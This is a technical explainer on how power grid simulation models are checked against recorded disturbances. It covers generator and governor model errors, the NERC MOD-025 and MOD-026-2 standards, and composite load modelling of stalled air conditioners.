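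Bonneville's experience suggests that 60 to 70 percent of the models that plant owners developed did not accurately predict how the plants behaved in recorded disturbances. Models of stabilizers and governors were often poor even after the plant's initial tests. The percentage depends on what Bonneville's engineers accepted as accurate, but it is high enough to show that a test report does not guarantee a good model.

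### What small disturbances leave untested

Neither method usually pushes a plant to its limits. Engineers keep the voltage step small partly to avoid triggering limiters, which would obscure the behaviour of the voltage regulator. A large step while the generator is connected could also swing it from absorbing a lot of reactive power to producing a lot, and disturb the surrounding grid. Engineers therefore make larger steps with the generator disconnected. In a worked example from NERC, driving an exciter to its maximum voltage takes a step of at least 3.64 percent with one set of gains and 8.3 percent with another.

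Most recorded disturbances are mild as well. A model can therefore match every test even if its limiters are missing or have the wrong settings. A 2 percent step at McNary would probably not have revealed the protection fault that tripped its generators in 1996, because the equipment malfunctioned only at high field voltage. Engineers can test limiters separately, and WECC (2020) lists a guideline from 2000 for testing over-excitation limiters. Trip settings also need to be checked separately.

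### Governors that do not respond

A governor test shows what the governor can do, but a planner also needs to know how operators run the plant. The key setting is droop, which relates a change in frequency to the change in power that it should cause:

droop = (Δf / f) / (ΔP / P_rated)

Suppose that a 500 MW unit has a droop of 5 percent and the frequency of a 60 Hz grid dips by 0.1 Hz. The unit should add

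ΔP = (0.1 / 60) / 0.05 × 500 MW ≈ 16.7 MW

If the governor has a deadband of 0.036 Hz and responds only to the part of the dip beyond it, the unit adds 10.7 MW. If operators run an identical unit at fixed output, it adds nothing, though its data sheet still lists a droop of 5 percent. A unit already at full output also adds nothing. At some plants, the governor responds, but a slower load controller then returns the output to its target, usually within 30 to 60 seconds.

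Engineers can measure droop by comparing the speed reference with the turbine's actual speed at several levels of output. In one example in the guideline, the gap grew from 0.47 to 3.72 percent as the output of a gas turbine rated at 172.8 MW rose from 20 to 160 MW, which corresponds to a droop of 4.01 percent. The figure would be correct but irrelevant if the operators then returned the unit to fixed output.

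By the early 2000s, western engineers had recorded many cases in which frequency dipped further after the loss of a generator than the simulation predicted. Power on the California-Oregon Intertie also rose by more than predicted. In May 2001 they tested the whole western grid to find out why. They switched off automatic generation control throughout the interconnection, so that only the governors would respond, and disconnected generation at Grand Coulee and Hoover dams.

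NERC's white paper reports that a large portion of the thermal plants in the southern part of the grid were running at fixed output. Load controllers that withdrew a plant's initial response were also widely used. These practices help explain both mismatches. If southern plants do not respond, the frequency falls further, and plants elsewhere have to make up more of the loss. When the loss is in the south, more of that power has to come over the intertie from the north.

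After the 1996 outage, engineers had removed the governors of large steam units from their studies. The western council later used historical PMU and control-room records to sort individual units into those that responded, those on load control and those at fixed output. It added these operating practices to its study cases and checked the results against several large generator outages in 2002. According to the white paper, the change had a "huge impact" on the calculated transfer capability of major western paths.

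### Tracing a mismatch to its source

The shape of a mismatch gives an experienced engineer some idea of where to look. The table gives rules of thumb, which assume the recording is sound.

| Difference between simulation and recording | Likely source | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive power rises too slowly or too far after a voltage dip | Exciter | Gains, type of exciter, field voltage |
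| Real power settles at the wrong level after a frequency dip | Governor | Droop, deadband, whether the unit runs at fixed output |
| Swings in real power die away faster in the simulation | Stabilizer | Whether it is in service, and its gain |
| Swings have the wrong period | Generator | Inertia and reactances |
| The first few seconds match, but then the real plant returns to its old output | Plant or load controller | Whether the model includes one |

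A stabilizer failure that Bonneville detected from recordings at Grand Coulee in 2009 fits the pattern. Some mismatches involve more than one quantity. For an 800 MW steam unit in the West, the model mispredicted both reactive power and the size of the swings in real power.

If a model omits a plant controller, the error appears only in a recording long enough to capture the controller's response. In one test of a 112.8 MVA unit, the engineer raised the voltage reference by 2 percent, and a plant-wide controller cancelled the change within 10 seconds to bring reactive power back to its target. The standard exciter model could not reproduce this because the controller was separate equipment. Adding a model of the controller would fix the mismatch, whereas retuning the exciter model would make its response wrong in the first few seconds.

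A mismatch can also come from the position of a component in the model. The 2018 guideline describes a model that did not match a 225 MVA gas turbine's response to a frequency dip. With no deadband, the model reacted to small frequency changes that the real unit did not respond to. With a deadband of 0.033 Hz, it matched the initial response but not the unit's return to its earlier output as the frequency recovered. The planning engineer eventually got an excellent match by moving the deadband to a different point in the control diagram.

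### Correcting the model of a nuclear plant

Bonneville used playback to correct its model of the Columbia Generating Station, a 1,100 MW nuclear plant in Washington State. Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues report that its engineers built a new model from recordings of four disturbances, then checked and recalibrated it with ten later ones. Bonneville estimated that avoiding an off-line test saved the owner $100,000 to $700,000 in revenue. At an assumed $30 per megawatt-hour, that would be about 3 to 21 hours of the plant's output.

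The plots show a much closer match after the correction, but the paper gives no numerical measure of the error. Each of the ten later disturbances tested the model as it stood at the time, but once engineers had used a recording to adjust the parameters, a match with that recording was no longer an independent check.

Software can do much of the adjustment. *Generator dynamic model validation and parameter calibration using phasor measurements* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2013) combined playback with a method for identifying the parameters. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, sells a tool that runs repeated simulations within bounds the engineer chooses. Duke Energy has used it on its entire North Carolina fleet. An engineer still has to rule out structural errors, such as the misplaced deadband.

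### Plants without rotors

Many of these tests have no direct equivalent at a solar or battery plant, because it has no exciter or turbine governor. An engineer can still step the voltage or power setpoint at the plant controller, which coordinates the inverters, and play recordings from the point of connection back into the model. NERC issued a separate guideline for such plants, *Power Plant Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources* (2018).

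Bob Zavadil of the consultancy EnerNex described his early approach to modelling wind plants at NASPI's 2013 workshop. He started with a generic turbine model, scaled it up to represent the whole plant, and adjusted it until its behaviour resembled the recorded events. He pointed out that useful disturbances were rare, so a plant might run for a long time before anyone could check its model. Texas has dealt with part of the problem by requiring PMUs at plants larger than 20 MVA that entered service after 2 January 2017.

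Engineers can't choose which kind of model to use from recordings alone. Because of the limits of positive sequence models that NERC's 2025 draft rationale describes, a close match after a balanced disturbance is little evidence that the model will be accurate for an unbalanced one. Comparing the model with an EMT model of the same plant can help, but the EMT model is also a simulation, so someone still has to check it against measurements. Engineers also need to inspect the settings at the plant, because of the mismatches that Texas RE found.

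## What the generator standards require, from MOD-025 to MOD-026-2

The kind of plant testing that the western council ordered after 1996 is now legally required across the United States. NERC's standards on modelling and data have the prefix MOD, and the digit after the second hyphen is the version number. MOD-025 covers how much real and reactive power a generator can produce. MOD-026-1 covered the model of its voltage control, and MOD-027-1 covered the model of its governor. On 1 April 2026, MOD-026-2 replaced both and extended the rules for inverter-based plants.

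### From western tests to a national rule

FERC certified NERC in 2006, which made a binding national rule possible, but NERC's board did not adopt MOD-026-1 until February 2013, and FERC approved it in March 2014. The standard's most important requirement was that plant owners give their transmission planner a verified model. According to a schedule from Texas RE (2020), owners had to do this for 30 percent of their covered capacity by July 2018, 50 percent by July 2020 and all of it by July 2024.

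The first national deadline for a verified model came nearly 22 years after the August 1996 outage, and the rule didn't cover every eligible plant until nearly 28 years after it. MOD-026-1 then stayed in force for only 21 more months.

### What the first three standards asked of owners

The table gives the main terms of the three standards. Ratings are in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which combine real and reactive power.

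| Standard | What the owner must show | Size threshold | Interval | Planner's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD-025-2 | The real power the unit can produce, and the reactive power it can supply and absorb | Units above 20 MVA, plants above 75 MVA | 5 years | Receives the results |
| MOD-026-1 | That the model of the exciter, stabilizer and plant voltage controls matches a recorded voltage change | 100 MVA in the east, 75 MVA in the west; in Texas, 50 MVA for a unit and 75 MVA for a plant | 10 years | Replies within 90 days |
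| MOD-027-1 | That the model of the governor and load controls matches a recorded response to a change in frequency or speed reference | Same as MOD-026-1 | 10 years | Replies within 90 days |

MOD-025 addresses the error that made the simulated Palo Verde and lower Columbia plants supply too much reactive power. It requires a measurement of capability, which the planner can use to set the limits in the power flow model, but it does not require a comparison with a dynamic simulation. NERC (2022) drafted a new version, MOD-025-3. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), issued on 1 April by ReliabilityFirst, which oversees compliance in the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states, does not list it among upcoming standards, so MOD-025-2 appears to be still in force.

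The thresholds in MOD-026-1 left out many smaller machines, but a planner could bring one under the standard by giving a technical justification. NERC's *Reliability Standard MOD-026-1* defines this as showing that the unit's or plant's simulated response does not match its measured response. The planner therefore needed a recording of the plant before it could demand a better model, and many smaller plants had no suitable recorder.

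Under both MOD-026-1 and MOD-027-1, the planner had 90 days to tell the owner whether a submitted model was usable. To be usable, a model only had to start up in the simulation program without errors, produce nearly flat output when nothing disturbed the grid, and settle after a disturbance if the rest of the simulated grid was stable. A model with the wrong stabilizer gain could pass all three checks. The evidence of accuracy was the owner's comparison of the model with a recording, and neither standard specified how closely the simulated and recorded curves had to match.

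A planner could meet its 90-day deadline by checking that a model ran properly, without testing it against measurements from a new disturbance. This may help explain why Bonneville found so many inaccurate models among those that plant owners had developed.

### Why the old rules did not suit inverter plants

MOD-026-1 and MOD-027-1 applied to large solar and wind plants but were written with synchronous machines in mind. A NERC task force reviewed the standards in a white paper approved in March 2020. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025), a draft schedule for the new standard, repeats the white paper's main finding that the old verification methods did not check most of the parameters in an inverter-based plant.

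When an engineer steps the voltage setpoint of an inverter-based plant by a few percent, the plant controller sends new targets to the inverters, which adjust their output over the next few seconds. This tests the plant controller and the slower control loops. Other parameters determine how an inverter responds when a nearby short circuit halves the voltage, including how it divides its limited current between real and reactive power, when it stops injecting current and how fast it recovers. A small step never activates these parameters, so a model could match the test perfectly with arbitrary values for them.

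A synchronous generator has untested limiters too, but its rotor and windings follow well-known physics even in a severe fault. An inverter's response depends much more on its software.

NERC issued a Level 2 alert about the quality of inverter models in 2024, which recommended actions, and a Level 3 alert in 2025, the highest level, which listed actions NERC considers essential. Texas RE's *Recent Changes Affecting MOD-026-1* (2025) advised owners to check that their control software version was compatible with the model they submitted, and to compare parameters carefully before submission. In *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027*, Williams wrote for Texas RE that both standards were priorities for compliance monitoring in 2026 because of the continuing risk that inverter models do not match real behaviour. He also warned that smaller owners relied too heavily on outside modelling firms.

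Replacing the old standards took six years from the white paper. NERC put three drafts of MOD-026-2 to a vote between July 2022 and July 2023. In October 2023, FERC issued Order No. 901, which told NERC to write standards for inverter-based resources covering data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance. As FERC later summarised it, the order required plant owners to install disturbance recorders and required planners and operators to validate plant models against the recordings. It also required a uniform verification process, so that models of inverter plants and synchronous plants would meet the same minimum requirements.

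The order added twelve directives to the drafting team's work, and NERC had until November 2025 to file the result. The new standard received 83.3 percent approval in the final ballot in October 2025, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2025) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. FERC approved the standard on 19 February 2026.

### Which equipment MOD-026-2 covers

The August 2025 draft of NERC's *MOD-026-2* has seven requirements. NERC posted one more draft before the final vote, so the approved wording differs in places, but FERC's order confirms the main provisions.

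MOD-026-2 drops the regional thresholds. It covers synchronous machines that meet NERC's general definition of the bulk electric system, which broadly includes units above 20 MVA and plants above 75 MVA connected at 100 kV or higher. For a single machine in the eastern grid, the threshold has fallen from 100 to 20 MVA. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard MOD-026-2* (2022) explains that tying the standard to the definition means it will not need amending whenever the definition changes.

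The standard covers inverter-based plants that belong to the bulk electric system, or that total at least 20 MVA and connect at 60 kV or higher. It also covers high-voltage direct-current lines and two kinds of equipment that support voltage on the transmission network: synchronous condensers, which are rotating machines that supply reactive power without a turbine, and FACTS devices, which do the same kind of work with power electronics.

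Several of these provisions address faults that engineers found in the 1996 model. The Pacific DC Intertie was one of the worst-modelled parts of the western grid, and owners of direct-current lines now have to supply validated models of them. A synchronous plant's model must include any load controller that affects the plant's response, so it would show whether the plant withdraws its initial governor response after a minute. Automatic generation control is expressly excluded, although it was one of the five corrections that engineers needed to reproduce the August outage. The exclusion makes sense for a model of a single plant, because a control centre sends the signals, but somebody else has to supply that part of the simulation.

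Under the draft, the planner specifies which limiters and protection the owner of a synchronous machine must model, and may specify few. For inverter plants, the owner must always model the functions that limit output and those that directly trip the plant.

### Two checks on each model

Under the old standards, an owner could concentrate on matching one recorded response. MOD-026-2 requires both verification and validation of every model.

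To verify a model, the owner documents that its adjustable parameters represent the design and settings of the equipment in service. If the owner cannot verify a parameter, it must identify the parameter and explain why. This gives the planner a list of uncertain values, which it could not get from a well-matched curve.

To validate the model, the owner compares it with measurements of two events, one involving voltage or reactive power and one involving frequency or real power. Either can be a staged test or a real disturbance. In the August draft, a frequency disturbance of at least 0.04 Hz in the eastern grid, or 0.08 Hz in the western and Texas grids, qualifies if the plant was set to respond to frequency.

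The eastern minimum is very low. Take the 500 MW unit with a 5 percent droop and a deadband of 0.036 Hz described earlier. If its governor responds only to the part of the dip beyond the deadband, a 0.04 Hz dip should raise its output by

ΔP = (0.004 / 60) / 0.05 × 500 MW ≈ 0.7 MW

Normal variation in the plant's output could hide a change that small. The same unit should add about 7.3 MW after a dip of 0.08 Hz. To learn about the governor, an owner should choose a larger event or stage a test.

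The standard also allows some owners to submit a statement in place of a test. The owner of a plant that does not respond to frequency in normal operation can state this in writing, so the planner at least knows not to count on a response. The owner of a plant that has run at 5 percent of its capacity or less over the past three years can skip the ten-year resubmission by sending a statement every year. If several identical synchronous units of up to 350 MVA are at the same site, the owner can test one and explain why its model applies to the others, but must choose a different unit in each ten-year period. That exception assumes that the units' settings and condition are identical, and a test of one unit would not reveal a failed stabilizer on another.

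### Using EMT models for severe faults

Owners of inverter plants, direct-current lines and FACTS devices must also provide an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model. The model must represent the whole facility, including the plant controller, transformers, internal cables and the protective functions that can trip the facility.

Validating a plant's EMT model requires evidence that it behaves correctly in a severe fault, but nobody wants to cause one on the grid for a test. The draft therefore requires two comparisons. The owner first provides a comparison of an individual inverter's EMT model with a large-disturbance test of the real hardware, usually carried out by the manufacturer. The owner then simulates large disturbances chosen by the planner in both the facility's EMT model and its positive sequence model, and compares the results.

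This is a considerable improvement on a small voltage step, because it tests the behaviour that matters during a fault. But each stage of the validation depends on the one before. A factory test shows how one inverter behaved with the firmware and settings installed that day, and the plant may contain many inverters with different firmware or settings. The comparison between the two facility models shows only whether the simulations agree. The draft also lets the owner omit the hardware test if it cannot obtain results and documents the reason.

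### What the planner now has to review

Each transmission planner and its planning coordinator must jointly write the requirements for models in their area. After receiving a model, the planner has 90 days to decide whether the model and its documents meet those requirements. If the planner rejects the model, it must explain why, and the owner then has 90 days to send a corrected model or a technical justification for keeping the existing one. If the planner later finds a deficiency, it can ask for a review, and the owner has 180 days to answer.

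This review can be stricter than the old usability check, but the standard sets no numerical tolerance for a match, so each planner decides how strict to be. One planner could require a close fit to every recording while another accepted any plot that looked reasonable. A company with plants in both planners' areas would then face different tests for the same equipment.

Local requirements can be demanding. Perez (2026), in *MOD-026-2 Updates*, a presentation for Texas RE, reported that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the Texas grid, now runs each model for 20 seconds with no disturbance and rejects it if it drifts. Runs of 3 to 5 seconds were often enough when most plants were synchronous, but the longer run can expose control instability that takes more time to appear. The test checks whether a model is well behaved, but a recording is also needed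 to check whether the model is right.

The owner also has 180 days to send an updated model after changing hardware, software, firmware, control modes or settings in a way that alters the plant's dynamic response. For an inverter plant, this requirement may matter more than the ten-year cycle, because a firmware update can change the plant's behaviour in an afternoon. But the requirement depends on the owner recognising that the update has changed the plant's response.

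Finally, an owner can request the model that the planner is using for its plant, and the planner must provide it within 90 days. The owner can then check whether the planner is still using an old or altered version.

### The dispute over older inverter plants

The EMT requirement has an exception for legacy facilities, which entered commercial operation before the standard took effect. The owner of a legacy facility must supply an EMT model only if the planner identifies the facility as needing one. Even then, the owner is exempt if the original manufacturer no longer supports an EMT model for it.

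Six grid operators, covering Texas, New England, New York, much of the Midwest, the mid-Atlantic and the central plains, asked FERC to remove the exemption for unsupported plants. They supported the standard as a whole but argued that the exemption "inappropriately shifts the burden" of obtaining a model from owners to planners, who have neither access to the plant nor detailed knowledge of it. Without those models, they said, planners could not accurately assess a grid with many inverters, because positive sequence models are inadequate there. They also thought that manufacturers would have less reason to maintain models throughout a plant's life, and that owners would have less power to insist on it. They noted that the definition of a legacy facility included plants still being connected to the grid.

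NERC replied that an owner without the manufacturer's help would have to work out the plant's behaviour through extensive testing. This would be expensive, and it could endanger the grid, because the owner would have to deliberately stress the plant to see how it responds to large disturbances. Planners could instead use a generic EMT model with parameters from similar plants. NERC did not expect the exemption to weaken manufacturers' incentives, since it applied only where support had already ended. It also expected fewer plants to qualify over time, as newer ones with EMT models available came into service.

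FERC sided with NERC. It accepted that developing a specific model for unsupported equipment would impose a heavy financial and technical burden and that stress tests might put reliability at risk. It gave "due weight" to NERC's expertise, and the operators had not persuaded it that the reliability risk was significant enough to justify removing the exemption. It expected the exemption to have a limited effect because owners of plants that still had manufacturer support would have to provide a model when needed, and owners claiming to have no support would have to document that. FERC also clarified that the standard does not override a grid operator's own rules for plants still waiting to connect. If the operator performs an EMT study during the connection process, the developer must still provide a validated EMT model.

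NERC's point about stress testing is strong, but its proposed substitute is weaker. A generic model with borrowed parameters lacks the manufacturer's control code, so it may miss the control problem that led the planner to ask for an EMT study. Recordings of real disturbances could help check the model without deliberately stressing the plant, though severe disturbances are rare.

The number of exempt plants may not shrink as steadily as NERC expects. Under the August draft, a plant must have entered service by a set date to count as legacy, but manufacturer support can end at any time. A plant that opened in 2025 could become exempt years later if its manufacturer ended support. FERC expects the effect to be limited, but it gives no estimate of how many plants qualify now, so that expectation is hard to judge.

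### Deadlines, and the gap before 2029

Sources differ slightly on when MOD-026-1 ended. NAES, a power plant services company, reports that NERC lists it as inactive from 30 March 2026. Under the implementation plan, it was retired immediately before MOD-026-2 took effect on 1 April, so the old standard ran until the end of March.

Most of the new duties start much later. Perez gives these dates:

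| Date | What becomes mandatory |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | MOD-026-2 takes effect; no requirement is yet mandatory |
| 1 April 2027 | Planners and coordinators must have joint model requirements, and planners must share models on request |
| 1 April 2029 | Owners must supply, validate and update models, and planners must review them |

The August 2025 draft of the implementation plan put model sharing in 2029 as well, but that date no longer applies. Order No. 901 requires full implementation by 1 January 2030.

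Because the old standards have ended, owners whose ten-year resubmission falls between April 2026 and April 2029 can wait until the end of that period. A model last verified in April 2016 could be nearly 13 years old before the national standard requires another check. The owner of a plant that began operating in April 2025 would have had a year to submit a verified model under the old rules, but now has until April 2029. If an owner changes a plant's controls in November 2026, the national deadline for an updated model is also April 2029, rather than 180 days after the change.

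Local rules can fill some of this gap. Perez noted that ERCOT's planning guides and a plant's connection agreement may require an updated model sooner. Perez also strongly recommended that owners not wait, because outdated models affect the studies that planners and operators rely on. But until a planner has published its new requirements, it need not review an early submission, and it may later find that the model does not meet them.

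Waiting until the last year carries a risk. ReliabilityFirst warned in its *CMEP May 2026 Update Letter* (2026) that many companies already faced long waits for outside firms to do required work, such as validating EMT models under MOD-026-2.

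## Modelling load: stalled air conditioners and slow voltage recovery

Planners know less about load, the demand that a grid model places at each substation, than about any other part of the model. A generator's owner can inspect and test it and send the planner a model, but load has no single owner because it consists of whatever thousands of customers have switched on at the time. Bonneville's engineers faced this problem after August 1996, when they had to estimate how much of the Northwest's demand came from motors. Much of what the industry has learned about load since then comes from studying events in which stalled air conditioners hold the voltage down for seconds after a fault.

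### Why planners know so little about load

A customer's meter measures energy use but doesn't identify the devices using it or record how they react when the voltage dips for a tenth of a second. The mix of devices also changes with the hour, the season and the weather. NERC's *Dynamic Load Modeling* (2016), a technical reference for planners, shows that residential load can double between a 75°F day and a 103°F day, while commercial load rises by about 30 percent. On residential feeders (the lines from a substation to its customers) like those NERC studied, air conditioning accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the summer peak. In California, air conditioning makes up a large part of peak demand but much less of annual consumption, so an estimate based on yearly energy use would miss much of the air-conditioning load at peak.

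Surveys of customers' equipment also go out of date as electronic devices replace older equipment. An incandescent bulb draws less power when the voltage falls, but many of these devices draw more current to keep their power constant.

Engineers can test one air conditioner on a bench, but they cannot stage a test of everything on a feeder. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) gives this as a main difficulty in load modelling in its *Technical Reference on the Composite Load Model* (2020). NERC's 2010 white paper suggested that load modelling illustrates the need for engineering judgment, perhaps more than any other kind of modelling.

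### The static model and what it leaves out

For decades, planners represented load with a formula that depends only on voltage:

P = P₀ [a_Z (V/V₀)² + a_I (V/V₀) + a_P]

P₀ is the real power at the starting voltage V₀. The three fractions add up to one and divide the load into constant impedance (Z), constant current (I) and constant power (P), so engineers call this a ZIP model. Reactive power has an equation of the same form, and some versions add a factor for frequency. In the 1980s, planners commonly treated real power as constant current and reactive power as constant impedance. If the voltage drops to 87 percent of normal, this modelled load draws 87 percent of its real power and 76 percent of its reactive power, which reduces the strain on the simulated grid.

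Some equipment, such as heaters, does behave this way. But the formula depends only on the present voltage, so when the voltage returns to normal, the load returns to exactly what it was before the fault. A real motor may have stopped in the meantime, and a stopped motor draws several times its normal current at the same voltage. Other equipment may have disconnected and draw nothing. No choice of the three fractions can represent a motor that draws very different currents before and after a fault.

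### How a short fault becomes a long voltage dip

Fault-induced delayed voltage recovery (FIDVR) starts with a short circuit on the transmission network. This lowers the voltage nearby until circuit breakers isolate the fault, often within about a tenth of a second.

That can be long enough to stop the compressor in a home air conditioner, whose single-phase motor has very little inertia. In one simulation, NERC used a 5 kW motor with an inertia constant H of 0.048 seconds. If the motor lost all its electrical torque while the compressor's load stayed at full torque, it would stop in 2H, or 0.096 seconds, which is about six cycles of a 60 Hz grid. After the same time, a large fan with an H of 0.5 seconds would still be turning at about 91 percent of its original speed, because it has more inertia and air resistance falls as it slows. The air conditioner can stop even sooner. In NERC's simulation,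 the electrical torque reversed at the start of the dip and briefly braked the rotor with nearly eight times its rated torque.

When the fault clears, the stalled motor usually can't restart, because single-phase motors produce little torque at low speed and the compressor is still full of high-pressure refrigerant. The rotor stays locked, and the motor draws about five times its normal current. In another of NERC's examples, stalling multiplied a motor's real power by four and its reactive power by about ten. When thousands of motors stall, the current they draw through the lines and transformers keeps the local voltage low even after the fault has cleared.

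Each compressor has a thermal switch, typically containing a metal strip that bends as it heats and disconnects the motor. The switches open at different times, so the voltage recovers over several seconds. It may then overshoot, because much of the load has disconnected while capacitors are still connected and generators still supplying extra reactive power. The switches later cool and close again. In one laboratory test, a switch reconnected its motor after about 42 seconds, but the pressure was still too high for the motor to start.

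Under the definition NERC adopted in 2009, fault-induced delayed voltage recovery (FIDVR) occurs when induction motors stall, the voltage initially recovers to less than 90 percent of its pre-fault level, and it then takes more than two seconds to reach the expected post-fault level. Eto (2015) set out this definition for planners in *Workshop on Fault-Induced Delayed Voltage Recovery (FIDVR) & Dynamic Load Modeling*.

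Larger three-phase motors are less likely to cause the problem. They usually have more torque at low speed, and many have a contactor, a switch held closed electrically that opens when the voltage falls too far. In Southern California Edison's tests of rooftop commercial air conditioners, the contactors opened before the motors could stall if all three phases sagged together. When only two sagged, most units stalled, but their compressors restarted within five cycles of the voltage recovering.

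### A small circuit

A simple calculation shows how stalled motors can hold the voltage down. It uses "per unit" values, which express each quantity as a fraction of a chosen base. Suppose that a grid with a fixed voltage of 1 per unit supplies a load of 1 per unit through a reactance of 0.1. Air conditioners make up 30 percent of the load, and all of them stall. At normal voltage they would draw five times their rated current, or 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 per unit, so they behave like a reactance of

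X_m = 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.667

The two reactances divide the voltage between them, and the load receives

V = 0.667 / (0.1 + 0.667) ≈ 0.87

The voltage stays at 87 percent until the stalled motors disconnect. At that voltage they draw about 1.13 per unit of reactive power, which is more than the real power the entire load drew before the fault. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of stalled load and for a weaker grid with twice the reactance.

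| Share of load stalled | Voltage, source reactance 0.1 | Voltage, source reactance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.71 |

On the stronger grid, raising air conditioners' share of the load from 20 to 25 percent is enough to take the voltage below NERC's 90 percent threshold. Planners rarely know that share so precisely. A survey for New England put single-phase air conditioners at about 25 percent of the region's load at the summer peak.

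The circuit leaves out the other 70 percent of the load, but adding it as plain resistance hardly changes the result. It treats the stalled motors as pure reactance, although real ones have considerable resistance. Using EPRI's default values for a stalled motor would lower the voltage from 0.87 to 0.86. The circuit also assumes that every motor stalls at once, that none disconnects and that generators do not respond. Its most serious omission is the transformer and feeder between the transmission network and the customers, where much of the voltage drop occurs.

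### What recordings show

Southern California Edison observed slow voltage recoveries in the late 1980s and attributed them to stalled residential air conditioners. EnerNex's *Fault Induced Delayed Voltage Recovery (FIDVR) Phenomenon* reports recovery times of up to 30 seconds and describes one event in which the voltage on a 230 kV circuit in the region fell to around 79 percent of normal. NERC also reported multiple events in Florida and the southeastern United States since the late 1980s, including one that affected the Atlanta area in 1998, but gave no voltages or durations. A later research programme at Lawrence Berkeley National Lab confirmed that stalled residential air conditioners were the cause.

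The most informative recordings come from Edison's Valley system, east of Los Angeles, which supplies about 1,500 MW of mainly residential and small commercial load at its peak. Edison put monitors on the small transformers that supply groups of houses. In one event, a PMU on the 500 kV network recorded a quick recovery, and the 115 kV voltage also recovered quickly, with a slight overshoot. But near the houses, some voltages took more than 15 seconds to recover, and some overshot to nearly 115 percent of normal.

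Suppose the transformer in the small circuit adds a reactance of 0.08 and the feeder adds 0.04, which are common defaults in load models. With 30 percent of the load stalled, the voltage is 0.89 on the transmission side but only 0.75 at the customers. A planner who compares a simulation only with transmission recordings could therefore get a fairly good match and still have the wrong voltage at the air conditioners, which determines whether they stall.

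### Measuring when an air conditioner stalls

Between 2006 and 2009, EPRI, Bonneville and Southern California Edison tested residential air conditioners in laboratories. As the engineers lowered the voltage, each motor drew more current until it could no longer turn the compressor and stalled. Hot weather made stalling more likely because the compressor had to work harder. In NERC's plot, the voltage at which the motors stall rises with outdoor temperature from 80 to 115°F, staying between 56 and 66 percent of normal.

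A fault on the grid is usually much shorter, so engineers also needed to know how long a dip must last to stall a motor. Bonneville and EPRI applied dips of different depths and durations. EPRI tested units from several manufacturers at 85, 100 and 110°F, some of them in 2010 and others between 2016 and 2018. A deep dip could stall a motor within two or three cycles, while a shallower one had to last longer. In 2019, NERC's load modelling task force used the results to recommend this relation for simulations:

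| Duration of dip | Voltage below which the motor stalls |
|---|---|
| 2 cycles | 45% |
| 3 cycles | 49% |
| 6 cycles | 51% |
| 9 cycles | 53% |
| 12 cycles | 55% |
| 15 cycles | 56.5% |

In the recommended model, motors do not stall at voltages above 56.5 percent. This threshold is an average across machines that stalled at different voltages. The model also uses a single curve for all temperatures, so it may be optimistic for the hottest days, when planners are most concerned about fault-induced delayed voltage recovery (FIDVR).

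### The composite load model

Engineers at Southern California Edison and Florida Power & Light tried to reproduce slow voltage recovery with models of three-phase motors, but the simulated motors did not stall the way air conditioners do, so they built a model that switches between a running state and a stalled state. They also had to represent the distribution network, because voltage drops between the transmission system and customers. WECC's 2001 interim motor model had neither feature, and in its simulations voltage recovered at once.

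WECC developed the composite load model to include both. The first version, in 2007, had only three-phase motors, and WECC added the single-phase air conditioner in 2009. In a simulation, the model replaces the single block of load at a substation with the parts below. The values are typical defaults from NERC and EPRI, and planners can change them.

| Part | What it represents | Typical behaviour |
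|---|---|---|
| Feeder equivalent | Substation transformer, lines and capacitors | 4 to 6% voltage drop between substation and customers |
| Motor A | Three-phase compressors in shops, offices and refrigeration | Inertia constant 0.1 s; constant load torque |
| Motor B | Large fans | Inertia constant 0.5 s; torque falls with the square of speed |
| Motor C | Pumps | Inertia constant 0.1 s; torque falls with the square of speed |
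| Motor D | Single-phase residential air conditioners | Stalls if voltage stays below 45% for 0.03 s |
| Electronic load | Computers, televisions, motor drives | Constant power down to 70% voltage, falling to zero at 50% |
| Static load | Heating, some lighting and other small loads | About half constant impedance, half constant current |
| Distributed generation | Rooftop solar and other small generators | Supplies part of the load; can trip |

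Motors A, B and C have equations for their speed and magnetic fields, so the simulation calculates how far they slow down. Motor D has simpler equations that give real and reactive power directly from voltage, with one set for running and another for stalled. It stalls when the voltage has been below the threshold for long enough. By default, 20 percent of the stalled motors restart once the voltage has been above 95 percent for 0.3 seconds. The rest stay stalled until their thermal switches open.

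The model calculates the heating of those switches as

θ = I²R (1 − e^(−t/T))

where I is the stalled current, R the motor's resistance while stalled, and T a heating time of 15 seconds. Motors begin to disconnect when θ reaches 0.7 and have all gone by 1.9. If the voltage at the motors stayed at 87 percent, the defaults would make them disconnect between about 3 and 10 seconds after stalling. At 75 percent they would draw less current and heat more slowly, and disconnection would take from about 4 to 17 seconds. A deeper voltage dip can therefore also last longer. (In a full simulation, the voltage would rise as motors disconnected, which would change the timing.)

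The electronic part represents equipment that cuts its consumption or disconnects when the voltage is low, as data centres sometimes do during faults. Another part represents distributed generation, such as customers' solar panels. WECC (2015) issued a specification for modelling it, and by 2020 EPRI described DER_A, a model that represents many small generators together, as the latest addition. Without this part, a planner who sees only the net demand at a substation may underestimate how much equipment customers are running, because their solar panels supply some of the power.

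### Where the parameters come from

Planners usually estimate the mix of loads from customer data. They start with the type of feeder, such as residential or commercial, and its climate zone. WECC's zones range from the wet northwest coast, represented by Seattle, to the desert southwest, represented by Phoenix. Planners then use surveys and typical daily load curves to estimate how much power goes to cooling, lighting, refrigeration and other uses at a particular hour. According to Tenza and Ghiocel, who studied the western model, a data tool prepares the load data for 24 hours and four seasons.

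The next step divides each use of electricity among the parts of the composite model, using factors that planners call rules of association. In New England's data, ventilation in grocery stores counts as 70 percent Motor B and 30 percent electronic load. NERC wrote that these rules rest mostly on engineering judgment and experience of customers' equipment, not on rigorous research. A percentage based on a survey of thousands of buildings can therefore look precise but still depend on a judgment about what kind of motor is in the fan.

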